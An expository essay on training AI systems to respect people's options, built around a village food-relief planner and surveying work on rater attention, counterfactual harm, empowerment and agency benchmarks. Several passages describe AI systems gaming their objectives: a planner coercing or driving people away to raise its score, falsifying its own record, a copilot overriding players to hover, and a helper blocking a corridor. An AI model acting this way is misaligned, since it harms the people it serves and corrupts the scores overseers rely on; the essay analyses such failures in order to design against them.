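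Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses raters who miss things. Language models commonly learn from people who compare two answers and say which is better. Under the standard method, a near-even split of votes is treated as a sign that the answers are nearly equal in quality, but Xing points out that votes may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to see. In Xing's model, the log odds of a vote (the logarithm of the odds for one answer over the other) equal the difference in quality times the rater's attention, plus any default leaning. With no default leaning, a quality difference of 2 and attention of 0.1 give log odds of 0.2, and so do a difference of 0.2 and full attention. In both cases about 55 per cent of raters prefer the better answer, so no number of such votes can distinguish the two.

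Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose most raters correctly prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, with log odds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The last figure is the largest because the gap between B and C is the easiest to see. The standard method gives each answer a single score, which here depends on its total margin over the others. A's total is 0.2 and B's is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so B ranks first. Xing also found similar inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They were larger than chance would produce, and no set of single scores could fit them, although that doesn't prove inattention caused them.

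Even fully attentive raters may not be enough. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent recovery rate, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. They define the harm of an action by how much better off people would have been under a default action, here no treatment. By this measure, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100.

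Clinicians could teach a system to avoid treatment 2 by deducting extra points for deaths that follow it. Suppose the disease then changes so that treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent, while treatment 2 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Both recovery rates are still 80 per cent, so the records look the same as before. A system retrained on the new records with the same scoring will keep choosing treatment 1, although it is now the one that kills patients. To correct the system, the clinicians would have to discover the change some other way and rewrite the scores.

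Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any fixed objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome (including one learned from human feedback), some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well for the person on average and harm her less. The proof assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, and that the person's preference between any two actions depends on their outcomes. It doesn't show that such changes are common.

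The researchers also used trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole to estimate how much benefit would be lost by avoiding harm. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduced the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object that counting the people an action harms can rank options in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm her compared with no treatment, and the same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would.

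They also note that a trial can't show what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. In the example from Richens and colleagues, a trial would show that 50 per cent survive without treatment and 80 per cent survive with it. Anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of all patients could be people who died because of the treatment and would have lived without it. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare treatments by their average value to patients. This never produces circular preferences, but if survival is all that counts, it makes treatments 1 and 2 equally good. Anyone who thinks a death caused by the doctor is worse than a death from the disease will find that hard to accept. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since extended the counterfactual approach to series of decisions.

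Counterfactual harm compares what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened, not with what she could have done, so it still does not measure lost options. Under policy Q, the fasters are better nourished than they would have been if the village had done nothing, so Q harms none of them if only nourishment counts. It harms all 50 if their wish to fast counts too. But Kim, who never found out that thugs would have stopped him leaving home, had the same Sunday he would have had without them. The counterfactual harm to him is zero, although he could not have gone out.

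### What the system may still know

A system trained on an objective that ignores options can still learn about them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They show that an observer can recover this knowledge by asking the system to achieve either of two goals, for instance that a door opens at most 30 times in 50 attempts or more than 30 times, and noting which one it pursues. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 30 shows how likely the door is to open.

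The estimate becomes more accurate as the system handles longer goals. If the true probability is one half, and the system does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible system on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.11. For goals of up to 501 steps, it is at most about 0.03. The original proof covered only systems that observe everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

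So a capable system that plans food relief may well have learned which villagers have full larders and how they respond to guards. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it applies only to systems that are competent at many goals, and the planner may have been trained on only one. The 2025 paper also proves that a system good only at achieving immediate results need not have learned any such model.

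A system can learn what options people have without learning to value them. If its objective is the number of people who eat, the most useful thing to know about someone who is fasting is how easily guards can make them eat, so a better-informed system may find policy Q sooner. A language model may have learned from human writing that forcing people to eat is wrong, and may keep some of that disposition, but training on the number of people who eat doesn't reward it for doing so. Designers would have to change the objective to reward people having options before the system's knowledge of those options could protect anyone.

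### Losses that appear later

A lost option can lower the score later, when someone needs it. Suppose the planner can feed 20 more people for a month each year by handing out the village's emergency grain. The harvest fails one year in five, and without the grain 200 people then go hungry for a month. On average, handing out the grain feeds 20 people for a month each year and leaves 40 hungry for a month, so a system trained on a long enough record will learn to keep it. But about half of all three-year periods contain no failed harvest (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and a system trained on one of those will learn to give the grain away.

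Training on outcomes corrects a system's mistakes about options that people eventually use. It does not correct mistakes about options that are valuable only because people can refuse them, such as dinner for a man who always fasts.

Companies can also watch whether users leave. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends signals that correlate with long-term satisfaction, such as whether people keep using the product. This can reveal some lost options, because a user who can no longer find what she wants may go elsewhere. But whether she leaves depends on whether she has anywhere to go. Someone whose friends or work are all on one platform may stay however badly it treats her, and her continued use will be recorded the same way as a satisfied user's.

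In the village, the score can rise when people leave. Suppose the planner adopts policy P, which leaves 50 people starving and 50 fasting, and then harasses the fasters until they move away. The number of people not eating falls from 100 to 50, the same drop as if the planner had fed the 50 who are starving.

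## Training systems with information about options

The planner in the last section improved its score by driving people out of the village, because the score counted only how many people were not eating. The easiest way for designers to remove that incentive is to record what each person could have had along with what she got, and to score the two together.

### Scoring outcomes and options together

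Suppose the planner earns 1 point for each person who eats by choice, f points for each person who fasts, c points for each person who eats under guard, and nothing for each person who starves. Both f and c lie between 0 and 1. (In the uptake formula, f was the share of people who fast. Here it is a number of points.) Policy P, which feeds 100 starving people and leaves the fasters alone, earns 900 + 50f. Policy Q, which feeds 50 starving people and sends guards to the 50 fasters, earns 850 + 50c. P is ahead by

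50 + 50(f − c).

This is zero only if f is 0 and c is 1, which amounts to simply counting the people who eat. Any other values favour P.

But the planner can mix the two policies, as in the last section, by forcing all 50 fasters to eat and feeding 83 starving people. That adds 83 + 50(c − f) points, compared with 100 for spending the same budget on food alone. If f is 0.2 and c is 0.6, P scores 30 points more than Q, but the mixture scores 3 more than P. Once nobody is starving, forcing fasters to eat raises the score whenever c is higher than f. A designer who never wants the planner to use guards should therefore set f at least as high as c. Someone who would force-feed a hunger striker to save his life thinks that c is sometimes higher, and has to specify when.

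It also matters whether the score is a total or an average. If the planner follows P and then harasses the 50 fasters until they leave, the total falls from 900 + 50f to 900. But the average per resident becomes 900/950, or about 0.947, which is higher than before if f was below 0.947. To avoid rewarding this, the designer can use totals or keep counting people who have left.

The harder problem is filling in the record. If f is 0.9 and someone has wrongly entered a starving woman as fasting, the planner expects to gain only 0.1 points by feeding her, so it will feed her last. This error does less harm when f is low, but the planner then gains more by forcing fasting people to eat. And if the planner keeps the record itself, it can gain 0.9 points by writing "fasting" beside a starving person's name, without feeding anyone.

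In practice, designers mostly log what a system offered, but people cannot always take up an offer. Ratti and Graves propose judging AI tools by the conversion factors around them, which such a log leaves out. A log that lists the kitchen's free dinner as an option for every resident is wrong about a man who is too ill to walk to the square.

### Varying the offers at random

A log can't show how people respond to things the system never offers. The bookshop in the last section displayed only its bestseller, but it could show the other book to 50 of every 1,000 visitors, picked at random. If half of the people who see it want it, the shop will sell about 25 copies, usually between 18 and 32, which is enough to show that the book is popular. If only one in ten wants it, the shop will sell about 5 copies to those 50 people, where the bestseller would have sold 25. The test would then lose the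 shop about 20 sales per 1,000 visitors.

A relief planner can't ethically pick people at random to go without food, but it can add offers at random. When there are fewer meals than hungry people, handing them out by lottery leaves no more people without food than the shortage already would. Designers have to exclude in advance any offers that are harmful in themselves, such as a free drink for a recovering alcoholic.

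Adding offers also improves the record. If someone refuses an added meal that she knew about and was free to accept, she could have eaten that day.

### Empowerment

The most demanding remedy is to reward the system directly for what people are able to do. Most attempts use a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. If A is what she does over the next few steps and Y is the situation at the end of them, her empowerment in situation s is

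Emp(s) = max I(A; Y | s), where I(A; Y | s) = H(Y | s) − H(Y | A, s).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for something certain. So I(A; Y | s), the mutual information, is how much knowing her actions reduces our uncertainty about how things turn out. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which she might choose each action, so her empowerment doesn't depend on what she actually does. When each action has only one possible result, her empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she could bring about.

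Measuring empowerment distinguishes Sen's two people. The man who fasts can end the day fed or hungry, so his empowerment over food is 1 bit, while the woman who starves can only end it hungry and has 0 bits. If she can ask for food at a relief office that feeds only half of those who ask, she has about 0.32 bits. A man under guard has 0 bits because he is fed no matter what he does. Total empowerment across the village is 950 bits under policy P and 850 under policy Q.

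Empowerment does not measure what the options are worth, however. A choice between two gruels that taste the same also counts as 1 bit if the planner treats them as different situations. Fayard and colleagues value options by how well people fare on several dimensions, and assume that an option adds nothing if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. That excludes hopping to work for someone who can walk. But if nourishment is the only dimension, it also excludes not eating, since dinner is better. Dinner is then the fasting man's only option with or without the guards, so they seem to take nothing from him. To avoid this, the designer has to include religious observance among the dimensions.

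### Helpers that do not know the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested empowerment as a way to help people without working out what they want. In one simulation, a person on a grid tried to reach a goal while heavy blocks hemmed her in. A robot could move the blocks but could not see the goal. One version of the robot guessed her goal from her movements, and another tried to increase the number of situations she could reach. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre and a block on each side of her.

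| Robot's method | Reached the goal | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The robots that guessed the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, and neither moved again. Robots using empowerment avoided this, but took nearly twice as many steps as robots that guessed correctly.

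Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A "copilot" program could override the player's commands. It earned points for successful landings but could not see the flags. In one version it also earned a small bonus for keeping the craft where it could reach many other positions. The researchers estimated the range of reachable positions from ten random continuations. Each person played 50 rounds with each version. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many destinations within reach but never took the craft to any of them.

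Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, found a similar failure. They rewarded a helper for the number of positions that another player, the leader, could reach. In one grid, the leader could get an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door, and a helper that looked far enough ahead did so. In another, the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader could reach few positions from inside the corridor. A helper that looked further ahead did not. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method with three look-ahead lengths, and none of them worked in both grids.

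In a game of collecting apples together, the helper did about as well as one that earned the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when it had these helpers than when its helpers shared its reward. The researchers suggest this is because the number of open escape routes gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches it.

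The problem in the corridor is a general one, because people often narrow their options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) gives the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. The family wouldn't want an assistant that discouraged them from having one. A longer look-ahead helped in the corridor because the leader could come out again, but it won't help when the loss of options is permanent, as when someone takes lifelong vows.

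### Options that people never use

True empowerment is hard to compute outside small simulations, so Myers and colleagues replaced it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actions and later situations, calculated for how she actually behaves rather than maximized over everything she might do. An assistant can learn this measure by watching her.

Their experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. The assistant worked with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 with the new method, 69 with a helper that moved at random, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the pair scored only slightly higher with the new method than with the random helper, 8.4 against 6.0. The researchers did not test the method with real people.

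Dropping the maximum brings back Sen's problem. If the man always fasts, observing his action gives no information, so his effective empowerment over food is 0, the same as the starving woman's, and it stays 0 if guards arrive. If there is a 1 per cent chance that he eats on a given day, it is 0.08 bits, and if he eats on half of all days, it is 1 bit. An assistant could therefore increase it about twelvefold by tempting him to eat on half of all days instead of 1 per cent of them, without giving him any new options.

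Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment over a long enough period sets a minimum on people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible situations and that people can eventually reach any of them. That may be a reasonable starting point for a helper that serves strangers, but it is a poor one for helping a man who keeps fasting.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. According to the paper, the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. By Myers and colleagues' formula, that is true only if there is some chance that the agent will use the key.

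### Assistants that write code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They train the assistant to write what is predictable and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each piece of training text, another copy of the model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant learns to write the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The combined probability is 0.81 for the first three words and 0.24 for all four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

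The researchers compared this assistant with an untrained one, limited to short suggestions, in a study of 18 people, 78 per cent of whom said they preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they accepted. The trained assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333. The participants solved competition-style problems, so the results may not carry over to ordinary software. The training text came from a language model's attempted solutions, so a model also stood in for the human whose decisions the assistant learned to respect.

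The method treats someone whose choice is predictable as if she had no choice. If a programmer always declines to collect users' data, the assistant will fill in her usual answer. Her ability to reject that suggestion protects her option to collect the data, whatever the probabilities are.

Other researchers test finished assistants. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests six kinds of behaviour that affect whether people keep control of their decisions. Language models write and check the test questions and grade the answers. The study found low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Support for agency did not consistently increase with a model's capability or its skill at following instructions.

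A test like this shows how an assistant replies but little about what its users could do afterwards. An assistant may tell a man to make his own decision when he has only one option. Tests with simulated users can't detect this, because those users have no lives outside the conversation in which to look for options.

### Several people at once

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows that an assistant can reduce bystanders' options by expanding its user's. In the village, a planner working for one family could buy the last grain as insurance and leave their neighbours with none.

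Adding up everybody's empowerment can overstate the options people have as a group. If a relief kitchen has one meal left for ninety-one villagers, a planner that assesses them one at a time gives each of them 1 bit of empowerment, though only one of them can eat. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier work on empowerment for neglecting how to combine several people's power, people's limited rationality, and whether they reach their goals. It proposes a measure that combines power fairly across people and over time. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and takes into account what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do. On such a measure, a planner scores higher if it tells a hungry woman about a relief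 office she hasn't heard of.

### London and Heidari's two entitlements

All these measures reduce a person's options to one number, but London and Heidari deliberately avoid this. They define a person's real freedom as the combinations in her capability set that meet a minimum level of certain basic capabilities. Their first condition for a permissible interaction with an AI system is that it must not take away all of a person's real freedom.

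The condition is deliberately weak. It allows an interaction to shrink someone's real freedom, as long as it doesn't leave that freedom empty and she gets a benefit in return. The condition rules out policy Q if bodily integrity counts as a basic capability, as it does on Nussbaum's list, but not if nourishment is the only one, since a man under guard can still be well nourished. For the starving woman, whose real freedom is already empty, London and Heidari add only a minimal duty not to worsen her access to basic capabilities, which a planner could satisfy without feeding her.

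London and Heidari's second entitlement is a better fit for someone who is fasting. It lets everyone pursue a reasonable life plan that doesn't infringe other people's basic entitlements, even one that takes them below a basic minimum. They say that respect for people's autonomy limits how far society can force them above that minimum. Their model records how well a life serves each of a person's goals separately, and doesn't assume that the person can rank every pair of lives. This describes people more accurately than a single score would, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each result. London and Heidari say that they don't currently intend their model for automated use, and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries to use it that way.

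### The estimate inside the reward

A planner that earns points for people's options needs information about those options, and it faces the same difficulty as the assessor with her survey. Suppose it estimates who has food from who eats. Policies P and Q both leave 900 people eating and 100 not eating. If the planner assumes that 5 per cent of people with food fast, it estimates under both policies that about 53 people have no food. The true number is 50 under P and 100 under Q. The two policies tie again because the guards changed the behaviour that the planner used to estimate people's options.

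The experiments mostly avoided this difficulty. Du and colleagues' robot could simulate the grid, so it could count where the person might go. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that estimating another agent's empowerment takes a list of its possible actions and a simulator, so observation alone is not enough. Their own measures need less, but in the apple-collecting and tag games they computed the reward directly from the leader's decision rule. Myers and colleagues did learn from observation, but they measured what people do instead of what they could do. Rewarding options directly therefore works best in games and some software, where designers know every available move.

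In the village, the planner can avoid the problem by supplying options itself. Suppose it delivers a meal to the door of all 200 people who are not eating, at a cost of 3 each. This costs 600, compared with 450 if it knew which 150 were starving, because it also buys meals for the 50 who are fasting. With a budget of 300 and people picked at random, it reaches about 75 starving people, compared with 100 under policy P. Everyone who still goes hungry after a delivery was offered a meal, so the planner can record the option without estimating anything. But the planner still won't know why someone refused. A woman with anorexia, a child whose parents send the meal away and a man who has stopped wanting what he could never have would all have the same entry as the man who fasts.

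Designers can also restrict the planner's actions. Enforcing a ban on guards requires only a log of what the planner did, not an estimate of anyone's options, and under the ban, simply counting the people who eat ranks P above Q. This remedy is the easiest to implement, but it covers only the methods that designers thought to ban. A planner that may not post guards or harass people could still spoil the food in the fasters' larders, leaving them only the kitchen's meals to eat.
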